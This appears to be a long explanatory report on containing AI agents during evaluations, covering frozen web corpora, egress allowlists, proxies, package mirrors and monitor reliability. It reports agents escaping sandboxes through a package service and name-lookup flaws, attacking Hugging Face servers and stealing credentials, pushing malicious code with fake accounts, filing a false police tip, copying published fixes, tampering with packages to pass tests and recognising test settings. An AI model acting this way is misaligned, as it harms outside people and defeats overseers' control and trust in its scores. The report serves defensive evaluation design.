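The research company FutureSearch built RetroSearch for Deep Research Bench, which has 89 tasks in eight categories, such as finding the original source of a claim. Bosse and colleagues filled RetroSearch with pages from automated searches that began with background reading on each topic and branched into more specific queries. A typical task had about 10,000 stored pages if it asked the agent to judge a claim, and about 111,000 if it asked the agent to gather evidence.

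When an agent searches, RetroSearch sends the query to Google and gets a current list of results. It looks up each page in its own database and in other archives, mainly Common Crawl (a public collection of web pages), and removes any it cannot find. A language model writes new summaries from the stored text, and the agent receives the list in Google's usual format. If the agent opens a result, it reads the stored page.

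RetroSearch therefore freezes the pages but not their ranking. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that the current order of results could give the agent some later information, but assume the effect is small. Over time, as new pages take the top places on Google, RetroSearch may also have to remove more results, and an old page that would answer the question may no longer appear at all. Common Crawl fills some of the gaps, but most news sites block it.

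Bosse and colleagues report that agents using RetroSearch performed about as well as agents on the live web. The researchers collected all their results within two months, partly to keep the stored pages close to the live ones. The comparison is good evidence that RetroSearch imitated the web of early 2025 well, but it can't show how well the live ranking will suit the stored pages several years later.

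RetroSearch also doesn't work with every product. Bosse and colleagues could not connect commercial research tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research to it, so they tested these on the live web. About a quarter of the tasks were based on published research that the agent was not allowed to read. They had to leave those tasks out of these tests because they could not block the pages for the commercial tools.

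Some questions require a frozen corpus. Between June and August 2026, FutureSearch tested agents on 2,386 forecasting questions about events whose outcomes were already known. On the live web, an agent could have looked up the outcomes.

### Should an agent cope with drift?

One objection to these precautions is that real websites change constantly and a useful agent has to cope, which is the argument Pan and colleagues make for testing on live sites. When a bank redesigns its website, a customer wants an agent that can find the new transfer page, and an agent that fails because a button has moved deserves a lower score.

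This is a good reason to include change in a test, but not to leave it uncontrolled. If a bank redesigns its site in June, agents tested in March and September use different versions of it, so the difference in their scores depends partly on the date. Testing both in September would be fair and would still reward the agent that handles the redesign better.

Some changes also make a task impossible. If an agent is asked to find a product that nobody sells any more, the best response is to say so, but a grader written when the product was still on sale may count that honest answer as a failure. Such tasks can also be dangerous, because agents with impossible goals have often taken harmful actions online.

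Evaluators can measure how well agents cope with website changes by making the changes themselves. *TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on recreated versions of websites from different periods. It gives several reasons for not using live sites. Important changes happen slowly, so evaluators would have to repeat their tests over a long time, and the correct answers might change in the meantime. Bot checks would also interfere, and they are likely to become stricter. With recreated sites, evaluators can give an agent the same task on the old and new designs on the same day and attribute a consistent difference in its results to the redesign.

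## How egress allowlists work and what they let through

Building copies of websites takes months, so evaluators often use the live internet and limit which parts of it the agent can reach. An egress allowlist does this by blocking all outgoing traffic except to named destinations. Unlike a blocklist, it stops requests to sites the evaluators didn't anticipate.

Software companies use allowlists mostly to keep secrets in and malicious programs out. Evaluators also need to keep answers out, and a list that works well for a company can be useless for that.

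### The path of one request

Suppose the agent in the bug-repair test tries to open a page on GitHub. *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*, by the software engineer simedw, describes what such a request has to pass through.

Egress allowlists deny traffic by default. A firewall, which filters network connections, drops everything the sandbox sends except traffic to a single address. At that address, a program called a proxy receives requests and forwards the permitted ones. Without the firewall, an agent could bypass the proxy by changing the setting that tells most programs to use it, or by writing a few lines of code that connect directly.

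Next, something has to convert the name github.com into the numerical address of a server. In simedw's set-up, the proxy looks up names and the sandbox can't. One reason is that a lookup sends a message outside the sandbox, so an agent could use it to send data out. Another is that a permitted name may lead to an address inside the company's own network, so the proxy checks the address as well as the name. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated environments, instead gives each sandbox its own lookup service, which follows the same rules as the proxy, according to Docker's *Isolation layers*.

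The proxy then compares the destination with the list and refuses the request if GitHub isn't on it. If GitHub is on the list, any further checks are limited to what the proxy can read. Websites encrypt nearly all their traffic, so a proxy that only forwards it can identify the site the agent is contacting, but not the page or whether the agent is reading or posting. To check those details, the proxy has to decrypt the request, inspect it and encrypt it again.

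Decryption works only if the programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's security certificate in place of the website's, and some don't. An evaluator can block those programs or let their traffic through unread. Docker's sandboxes block a connection they can't inspect if the decision to allow it depends on the page or the type of request, according to Docker's *Policy concepts*. In OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox software, a rule that doesn't name a protocol lets traffic through uninspected, according to NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies*. The same list of sites can therefore give an agent more freedom in one product than in another.

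### Allowing a domain, a path or a method

An allowlist rule can name a domain (the whole site), a path (the part of an address that identifies a page or group of pages) or a method (the type of request, such as GET for reading and POST for submitting). The examples below show what each kind of rule would let the agent do on GitHub.

| Rule | Read the bug report | Read the maintainers' fix | Post a comment |
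|---|---|---|---|
| Allow the domain | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an account |
| Allow the domain, for reading methods only | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allow only the bug report's path, for reading methods only | Yes | Only if the page quotes it | No |

NVIDIA's tutorial *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy* shows the effect of limiting which HTTP methods a sandbox can use. With no rules in place, the sandbox can't read anything from GitHub's API. After the user adds a read-only rule, a GET request succeeds, but a POST request to open a new bug report fails. An agent under this rule could still read the maintainers' fix, because fetching a fix uses the same type of request as fetching a manual.

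Only a path rule can separate the bug report from the fix, and path rules are laborious because the evaluator has to know in advance where everything the agent needs is. In Docker's notation, a rule for "/repos" matches only that address, while a rule for "/repos/**" matches everything below it at any depth. Domain rules are also easy to get wrong. A rule for example.com doesn't cover api.example.com, and a wildcard rule for the subdomains doesn't cover example.com. A rule may make the task impossible if it is too narrow, or let the agent reach the answer if it is too broad.

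Docker lets a request through if any rule allows it and no rule denies it. An evaluator who adds a read-only rule for GitHub has probably restricted nothing if an older rule still allows the whole site. The evaluator could fix this by removing the older rule or by adding one that denies POST requests.

### Ready-made lists in Codex and Docker

When OpenAI's Codex runs in the cloud, set-up scripts first install software with full internet access. The agent then starts work with access off by default. A user can turn access on and choose an empty allowlist, a preset one called "Common dependencies" or the whole internet. The user can also restrict the agent to HTTP methods that only read data.

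The preset's 71 domains are a reasonable selection for a programmer, and include GitHub, GitLab, google.com and PyPI, the public library of Python packages. In OpenAI's example, a hidden instruction in a bug report tricks the agent into sending part of a user's code to a stranger's server. Either the domain list or the method limit would stop this, because the server isn't on the list and the trick relies on a POST request. Neither would stop an agent from reading a published fix on GitHub or installing it from PyPI.

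Cutting access after set-up doesn't necessarily keep the fix out either. A set-up script that installs a package without specifying a version normally gets the newest one. If another package depends on the faulty library, the script could install the repaired version before the agent begins.

Docker's *Local policy* describes three presets for sandboxes on a user's own machine. "Open" allows all ordinary outgoing connections. "Balanced" blocks everything except a list of common services, including package libraries and code hosts, so it has the same problem as the Codex preset. "Locked Down" starts with an empty list, but the sandbox may still have network access because a kit, a package of settings for a particular agent, can add its own rules, which apply under every preset.

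Under the two stricter presets, Docker blocks a request that matches no rule and asks the user whether to allow it. If the user agrees, Docker adds a rule that allows the destination until somebody removes it. This is convenient for a programmer but risky in a test, because an evaluator who approves a site during the twelfth run may give later runs access that the first eleven did not have.

The names of such settings can also be misleading. Docker's *Network policies*, a page from March 2026, used "allowlist mode" for the setting that allows everything except what the user blocks, and "denylist mode" for the reverse. An evaluator who reports using an allowlist should therefore say whether it blocks destinations that aren't listed.

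### An allowlist for the bug-repair test

To repair the library bug, the agent needs other packages and may need documentation. If its controlling software runs inside the sandbox, that software also needs access to the model endpoint, the address where it sends text to the model. A natural first allowlist contains the model endpoint, GitHub and PyPI.

GitHub is the easier of the two sites to rule out. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision of the benchmark that Jain had used for Cursor's audit. With GitHub accessible, an unnamed leading model copied the maintainers' fixes word for word on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are 16% of the benchmark's original 731 tasks, so copying may have raised the model's score by up to about 16 percentage points, although the model may have failed some of the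 114 by chance the second time.

Models differ widely in how often they copy. Claude Opus 5 contacted code hosts in only 32 of 642 runs with the network open, and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. It almost certainly didn't need most of those downloads, because it solved 99.4% of the tasks when it could reach only the model endpoint. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents with web access on SWE-bench used it for less than 1% of their tool calls, and a manual check found no copying. *GameLogicBench* (2026) tested five combinations of model and agent software on tasks drawn from public video-game projects. With the network open, four of the five retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher than they did without access. If an evaluator leaves GitHub on the allowlist because one model rarely used it, another model may still copy from it.

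Public package libraries also host code, so an agent that can reach PyPI but not GitHub can still download the newest version of the faulty library and read the fix. CAISI found o3 reading fixes this way. Blocking the faulty library by name wouldn't fully solve this, since other packages the agent needs may depend on it.

A package mirror fixed at a past date closes this route. Suppose the maintainers finished the fix on 20 March 2024 and released it on 2 April. A mirror that stops at 31 March contains no release with the fix. An earlier date is safer, because the maintainers may have published a trial version with the fix before the official release. The best date is usually that of the old code the agent receives, since the maintainers could run that code with the packages that existed then.

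A package mirror frozen at a single date rarely suits a whole benchmark. If the benchmark's bugs were fixed between 2022 and 2025, a mirror dated December 2025 contains nearly every fix, while one dated January 2022 lacks packages that the later tasks need. Evaluators therefore have to give each task its own mirror date or store only the package versions that each task requires.

A tool called pypi-timemachine sits between the sandbox and PyPI and lists only the releases that existed on a chosen date. *TimeMachine-bench* (2026) uses it for tests in which agents update old programs to work with newer packages. Because the tool filters the live library rather than storing a copy, an old release that its maintainers delete from PyPI may disappear from the test as well. The filter also has to be the only route to the packages, because an agent that can reach PyPI's file server directly may be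 able to request a release from after that date by its address.

A stored mirror avoids these difficulties. The evaluators download the permitted packages once and put them on a machine with no internet connection. They can also install everything in the sandbox beforehand. Dan and colleagues did this, and their final allowlist contains only the model endpoint. They also turned off web tools that run outside the sandbox. *E2E-SWE* (2026) similarly restricts access in a test where the agent writes a whole program from a specification. The network is off both while the agent works and during grading, because an agent with access could download the original program.

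The table compares these options. Each row assumes that the agent can also reach its model.

| What the sandbox can reach | Answer leakage | Real-world effects | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub and PyPI, all methods | High, because both sites have the fix | Possible: the agent can post, or publish a package, if it gets an account | Pages and package versions change |
| GitHub and PyPI, reading only | High | Low | Pages and package versions change |
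| PyPI, reading only | High, because the newest version has the fix | Low | Package versions change |
| A date filter in front of PyPI | Low, if there is no other route to PyPI | Low, unless the agent gets past the filter | Small, since old releases can disappear |
| A stored mirror with a past date and no internet connection | Low | Very low | None from packages |
| The model endpoint only | Low | Very low | None from packages |

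Leakage is low but not zero in the last three rows. A model may reproduce the fix from its training data or find it in the sandbox. Agents can also cheat without finding the fix. Dan and colleagues report that with the network closed, some agents altered the packages stored in the sandbox to make the tests pass. The researchers therefore applied each agent's patch to a fresh copy of the code before grading it, which removes the agent's other changes.

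### What a permitted site can still do

An allowlist controls which destinations an agent can reach, so its protection depends on what those destinations contain and accept. Docker warned on its March 2026 page that allowing a broad domain such as github.com gives access to anything on it, including whatever its users post. Yet the same page includes github.com in its example of a list restricted to package managers. That entry may be fine for ordinary programming, but in the bug-repair test it would give the agent access to the fix.

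An agent can also affect other people through a site that accepts posts. The AISI agent that tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's project used GitHub. An allowlist with the Codex preset and no limit on HTTP methods would have permitted this. Allowing only methods that read data would probably have prevented it, but simedw warns that data can still leave through any destination on the list.

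The content of allowed sites can change while the allowlist stays the same. Even if an agent can read only a single bug report, someone can add a comment that explains the fix or links to it, so the agent may see different content in two tests run under identical rules.

simedw points out that allowlisting a model provider's domain permits every operation the provider offers there. If the provider runs web searches for the model on its own servers, a sandbox that can reach only the provider may still get search results.

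### OpenAI's package service and Hugging Face

A service on the allowlist may itself be connected to the internet, so an agent that takes control of the service also gets its connection. The main evidence for this is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model that it never intended to release. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a copy of JFrog's package service, Artifactory, that OpenAI hosted itself. When an agent needed a package, Artifactory could fetch it from the internet. OpenAI chose this design so that sandboxes would not have to contact public package libraries directly.

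| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet through flaws in the package service |
| 4–5 July | The service breaks down, and OpenAI finds that agents have compromised it |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume with a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt service |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in without knowing who is responsible |
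| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it stops the tests and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents expected Hugging Face to hold material about their tests. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset, and misused a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal and a user's account at another company. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

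When one agent tried to reach the internet from its sandbox on 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service. Hugging Face, in an account Willison quotes, also describes this service as one of the agent's main permitted routes. In Anthropic's case, by contrast, a misconfigured environment left supposedly offline agents connected to the internet. OpenAI's restriction worked, but it covered only the sandbox's own connection, not that of the package service beside it.

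OpenAI also gained little by repairing individual flaws. After the breakdown in early July, it fixed the weaknesses it had found, withdrew a shared password and limited the kinds of request that agents could make to the service. Agents got back online through a different, previously unknown flaw within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI could have removed the service's internet connection without knowing about that flaw.

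The behaviour also occurred outside hacking tests. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that referred to files on Google Drive, which the agent couldn't open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried, unsuccessfully, to get online through Artifactory. An allowlist that blocks something a task requires can therefore lead agents to look for a way round it. Even so, the hacking case was arguably extreme, because the model was unusually persistent, the agents had very large reasoning budgets and their task was to break into software. Most bug-repair tests give an agent much less reason to attack a package service.

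OpenAI first blocked all outgoing traffic from these sandboxes and removed Artifactory from the research environment. Its longer-term design allows traffic only to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk work may not connect to the internet, either directly or through another service. Separate controls on the sandbox and the wider computer cluster enforce these limits, so a single failure should not let an agent out. Further controls are meant to stop an agent from changing its own restrictions.

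High-risk work may still use a service that supplies stored web pages when a task needs them. For some other work, the same service can fetch live pages, so it presumably has its own internet connection, as Artifactory did. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach, and the safety of the new design depends heavily on how well it does this. A date filter such as pypi-timemachine has the same weakness on a smaller scale, because it needs an internet connection to pass requests to PyPI.

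### Making an allowlist stronger

The simplest improvement is to shorten the allowlist. Each extra site may contain an answer, and any site that accepts posts gives the agent a way to contact strangers. To find out which sites a task needs, evaluators can install the packages and apply the official solution themselves under OpenShell's audit setting, which logs requests that break the rules but lets them through. The log then shows which sites the list must include. Using an agent for this trial would be a mistake, because the audit setting would not stop it from contacting other sites.

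Evaluators should then make the remaining destinations read-only where possible, and replace live package libraries with stored mirrors that have no onward connection. Using stored mirrors would have mattered most in the OpenAI case. An agent that takes over such a mirror gains no route to the internet unless the mirror can reach another system that is connected. The mirror should also refuse uploads.

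Evaluators can use logs of refused requests to see whether an agent tried to look up the fix, even if the attempt didn't affect the score. They can also use the logs to find faulty tasks. If 40 of 50 agents request the same blocked file, the task probably needs it, and the evaluators should supply the file or drop the task before an agent looks for another way to get it.

The detail in a proxy's log depends on the stage at which the proxy refused the request. When OpenShell refuses a whole site, it records the site, the program that made the request and the reason, but not the page. When it refuses an HTTP method on a permitted site, it also records the method and the path. If an entry shows only github.com, evaluators need the transcript to tell whether the agent was looking for the fix or for a manual. They should also log permitted requests, because in the OpenAI incident the important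 traffic went to a service that the agents were allowed to use, and a log of refusals alone would have missed much of it.

Finally, evaluators have to check that the limits they wrote down are in force. An August 2026 edition of Docker's *Local policy* describes a command that reports whether the current rules would allow a given destination. This can catch a mistyped rule before a run starts, but it doesn't test the network. Docker's *Manage cloud network policy* recommends attempting a real connection from the sandbox and then reading the log.

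Docker doesn't copy the rules on a user's own computer to its cloud sandboxes, and the cloud rules can't restrict HTTP methods or paths. An evaluator who allowed only reading from GitHub on a laptop could therefore accidentally allow posting after moving the test to the cloud.

To check the network restrictions for the bug-repair test, the evaluators would try from inside the sandbox to open the fix on GitHub, install the repaired version of the library and send a POST request to each permitted site. All of these should fail, while installing an older package that the task needs should succeed. Trying to open an outside website from the sandbox would probably have exposed Anthropic's faulty set-up before the first run. The evaluators should also try to open an outside website from the package mirror, because checks made only from the sandbox can miss the kind of connection that OpenAI's agents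 used.

These checks need repeating because a software update or a new kit can change the rules between runs. OpenAI is adding automatic probes that regularly test whether its controls still work. These probes find mistakes and known weaknesses more reliably than unknown ones. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the incident, but the agents still got out through undiscovered flaws.

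## What offline tests miss, and how evaluators now decide on access

An agent with no internet access can't copy a fix from GitHub, send a false tip to the police or encounter a website that has changed since the last run. But it also can't do some of the things people would use it for. By October 2026, Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI had all tightened their limits on live access and accepted some loss of realism. How much realism a test loses depends mostly on the kind of task.

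### How much ability goes unmeasured offline

An agent that completes a task honestly has shown that it can do it, but one that fails may have the ability and lack only something else it needed. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound, and cautions that an ability shown in one context may not carry over to another. Cutting internet access can lower an agent's score, and so can other limits. For example, AISI has found that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability.

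An underestimate matters most near a safety threshold. The developer in the earlier example will strengthen safeguards once a model solves 20 of Cybench's 40 tasks. Suppose the model solves 18 offline and fails four others only because the sandbox lacks a tool that any attacker could download in a minute. A criminal with the same model could solve 22, but the developer sees 18 and leaves the safeguards as they are.

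Several researchers have given agents the same tasks with and without web access.

| Test | Agent | With web access | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBrowseComp (recent facts) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38.3% | Under 2% | Over 36 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | 56.8% | 7.9 points |
| SWE-bench Pro (bug repair) | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
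| SWE-bench Multilingual (bug repair) | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.6% | 76.9% | 12.7 points |

Ability that offline tests miss accounts for only part of these differences. LiveBrowseComp's questions cover facts too recent for the model to have memorised, so nearly all of its gap reflects search skill that an agent without tools cannot show. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic had blocked known sources of answers and marked answers wrong when it confirmed they were copied, so much of the gain probably came from useful research, though the tools may have helped in other ways.

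In the two bug-repair tests, much of the difference between online and offline scores came from copied fixes. When told not to look up the original repair, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored no higher online than offline, so legitimate web use gave it no measurable benefit.

None of these four comparisons involves hacking, where a missed ability could do the most damage. The argument that offline hacking tests understate ability relies more on examples, such as the agents CAISI saw reading software manuals and looking up numbers in FactorDB. Evaluators can store manuals in the sandbox, but FactorDB is harder to replace because it holds factorisations that other people have worked out, and an agent may not have enough computing power to repeat the work.

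An offline test can overstate an agent's ability if evaluators supply exactly the right materials. For example, if they put a file with the one factorisation the task needs in the sandbox, the agent would learn from it that it needs to factorise the number. Evaluators can reduce this problem by adding many irrelevant materials, as Chen and colleagues did when they built the document collection for BrowseComp-Plus.

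Stored pages work fairly well for research questions. On the BrowseComp-Plus questions, GPT-5's accuracy with Google was between its two results on stored documents. But LiveBrowseComp found that a collection stripped of its supporting documents can be worse than none. No stored collection can show whether an agent would find a newly published page, get past a bot check or correct a form that a real website had rejected.

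### Agents that recognise an artificial setting

Another argument for live access is that an agent may behave differently if its surroundings look artificial. In April 2026, AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

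An agent that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic and AISI both investigated the attack on the open-source project and found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagree about how much of the improvement in newer models came from better training and how much from recognising the test. If the models were only reacting to the test, customers may not see the same improvement.

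Live internet access doesn't reliably convince a model that the people it affects are real, and it exposes those people to harm. AISI gave Mythos 5 the real internet, and the model still argued that the people it was attacking were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues add that such invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. Missing tools are a better reason to grant access than realism, although evaluators can often supply the tools offline.

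### What Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI now allow

On 31 August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the agent may connect only to the model. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its declared scope.

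Anthropic at first cut off internet access only for some high-risk and hacking evaluations. On 9 October, after finding the false police tip and similar cases, the company extended the cutoff to all internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has dropped some public tests and moved others offline. Developers normally run public web-search benchmarks on the live internet, so Anthropic's future scores on them may not be comparable with its competitors'.

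Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products, so customers can still send Claude to live websites. The company's own evaluators cannot, for now, measure how well it behaves there. This is a drawback of the cutoff, because a customer's agent can also find a real police tip line.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. On 1 October, it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring runs in real time and reassessed the design of its tests and their environments. AISI describes these changes as the first phase of the work. Live internet access had been standard in AISI's hacking tests, but Anthropic says it no longer is.

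In August 2026, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had added controls to isolate higher-risk and untrusted work from the internet. The strictest controls applied to all hacking-related work and to its Astra models, which it thought might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Many Astra training runs and evaluations had to wait until staff could move them to the new isolated environments.

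In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of stored web pages that will replace it, where agents can practise browsing without accessing real sites. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". OpenAI also said that "most evaluation" does not need the live internet, so it may allow exceptions.

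OpenAI has a particular reason to be stricter in research than in its products. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that a model still in development may not have finished its safety training. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* again gave sandboxed containment as the company's approach during research.

Governments have begun to give similar advice. Australian guidance of 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers hacking tests and other work in which an agent can run code or use a network. It recommends using passwords and other credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It also warns organisations not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

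### The difficulty of disconnecting

An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained in September that almost everything they wrote about sandboxes drew five to ten replies telling the company to just unplug its models. The engineer said that training depends on many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in Fortune that disconnecting AI data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also questioned whether the safety benefit would justify the burden on a company that did this alone.

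OpenAI's design avoids much of the difficulty that Adler described because it cuts off the agents without moving the researchers. But researchers still have to start runs and collect results, and an agent could escape through any connection they use to do so. Anthropic had extended its own cutoff two weeks before OpenAI acted.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. The company then had its own agents attack these services. In almost every service, the agents found flaws that gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened its network restrictions.

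OpenAI gave a more reassuring account in a public statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). It said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the company's monitors. The two accounts are compatible if the routes were too limited to be useful, or if using them would have raised an alarm. Either way, OpenAI had to depend on its monitoring even in an environment that was supposed to be offline.

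Such tests were clearly needed by then, because on 20 September a model had exploited a mistake in the name-lookup system to escape the offline environment and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused its frontier training until 1 October. It now requires attack exercises of this kind, with large computing budgets, as part of the safety case for going ahead with frontier training or evaluation.

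### How reliable a monitor has to be

Anthropic will restore access when its measures reliably catch harmful behaviour, but "reliably" could mean many things. If evaluators stage 20 harmful actions and their monitor catches them all, it could still miss up to 14% of similar actions, at 95% confidence. To show a miss rate below 1%, they would need about 300 staged actions with no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to actions like the ones they thought to stage.

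A miss rate of 1% may also be too high. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If a monitor missed the behaviour in 1% of such runs, then

21% × 1% = 0.21% of all runs

would include an incident that nobody stopped. In 1,000 independent runs, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0021)^1000 = 88%

For a model that misbehaves in one run in 10,000, the same monitor would leave only a 0.1% chance. Evaluators therefore can't decide whether a monitor is good enough for live access without some idea of how often the model misbehaves, which they know least about when a model is new.

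The speed of monitoring also matters, because an agent could do a great deal on the open internet in an hour. In the system OpenAI described in August, small detectors check every piece of text the model produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system identifies a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm; if they can't, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

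Anthropic's classifier for sandbox escapes instead blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This suits live websites better, because an agent can submit a form in a second. But blocking makes false alarms do more harm, since each one ends a run that may have been harmless. If false alarms are more common on difficult tasks, they will also bias the score.

There is a good case for letting outsiders check these systems. Preparing for METR's review led Anthropic to discover its fourth break-in, and a company that wants to resume its tests has an incentive to conclude that its monitoring works.

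The signatories of an open letter published in October want organisations to keep models with hacking skills off the internet by default, and to record and publish containment failures. They also want an international body to set standards for containing these models. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) reports that the letter has 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

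Publishing reports of failures could help quite soon, because evaluators who read about a set-up error can check for it before their next run. In August, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company after a set-up error similar to the one in Anthropic's tests. Standards would take longer to agree on, and somebody would still need to check that companies follow them.

### A web-research test

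Suppose evaluators want to compare how well two agents answer 1,000 research questions. The best choice for most of the test is a large stored collection of pages, with tools that can only search and read. Both agents then search the same pages, no live website has to handle their requests, and the evaluators can repeat the test next year.

The collection may already contain copies of the questions and answers. Evaluators can search for these copies before the first run, and need to do so only once because the collection does not change. They may miss a paraphrased copy, and the models may have learned some answers in training.

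To claim that an agent is good at research on the live web, evaluators also need some live runs. They could have each agent answer 100 of the questions using the live web and compare the answers with its results on the stored pages. At 50 pages per run, this takes only 5,000 page requests per agent.

A sample of 100 questions can reveal only a large difference between the two settings. If an agent gets the same result in both settings on 80 of them, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. The evaluators would probably notice a gap of 10 points, but not one of 3. They would also have to allow for answers leaked only on the live web, since an agent that copied them could hide a real loss of accuracy.

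For the live runs, the agents should have a tool that can fetch pages but cannot submit anything. They should have no command line with its own internet connection, and a monitor should be able to block a request before it goes out. The remaining risk to other people is small, though an agent could still take paid data or put private information into a search query. Under its current policy, Anthropic would have to leave out the live runs.

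### A software-repair test

For the library bug, the agent needs access only to its model, because GitHub and the live package library both contain the fix and the evaluators can install the other packages beforehand.

A programmer would open the links in the bug report, so the evaluators should save those pages in the sandbox after removing anything that reveals the fix. They should then apply the maintainers' fix inside the sandbox and run the grader. If the fix fails there, the task is impossible as set up, and an agent may start looking for a way out of the sandbox.

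Agents may still fail a few tasks because the evaluators forgot to save a page. Evaluators can calculate the largest possible effect on the score by counting the tasks that depend on missing pages. If there are 6 such tasks out of 300, the offline test can understate the agent's score by at most 2 percentage points.

The larger remaining risk is that the model remembers a fix from training, which cutting network access can't prevent. Evaluators can compare the results with results on newly written tasks, as Ludwig and colleagues did with DeepSWE. A faulty sandbox could also give the model access to the answers. According to InfoCom, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got around the restrictions of a test environment built on AISI's framework and copied answers from GitHub.

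Offline tests also measure a narrower skill than software companies need, because working programmers often search for documentation. To measure the broader skill, evaluators would do better to give agents internet access on original tasks with no published fix than on old tasks whose fixes may be online.

### A test of attack skills

A hacking test needs realistic targets and tools, but these don't require internet access. Evaluators can build an offline range with its own package library, code-hosting site and simulated maintainers. An agent that tries to slip malicious code into a project there shows the same skill as the agent in AISI's July test, without a student having to spend time arguing with invented people.

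Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox before the evaluation. The model to be evaluated looks for weaknesses in the configuration, then tries to escape under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should be run offline, preferably inside a second sandbox. Evaluators should also confirm that every challenge has a solution.

The prompt should list the permitted targets and actions and word the limits as instructions. Anthropic's example is "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording is false if the network turns out to be open, as happened in Anthropic's own tests, but the instruction would still apply.

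The main drawback of testing offline is that the test may miss an ability. Evaluators can reduce this risk by reading the failed runs, adding any public tool that an agent tried to download, and repeating those tasks. If they can't supply the tools, they can report a range. In the Cybench example, the developer would learn that the model solved 18 tasks and might have solved up to 22. The upper figure exceeds the threshold of 20, so the cautious decision is to strengthen the safeguards, since a few unnecessary restrictions are easier to reverse than an attack on a stranger.

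Live access may still be worth considering when evaluators can't reproduce something important offline. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* summarises a proposal by the writer Ava Callegari to grant access in stages. An agent would start with simulated networks, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. It would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval.

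For most purposes, the second stage should be enough. The evaluators could rent servers on the public internet, so that the agent faced real network conditions while attacking machines the evaluators controlled. A firewall would have to block everything else, because an agent that failed against the rented servers might look for another way in. Unless the evaluators can both enforce that limit and stop a run immediately, they should keep the test offline and treat the score as a minimum.
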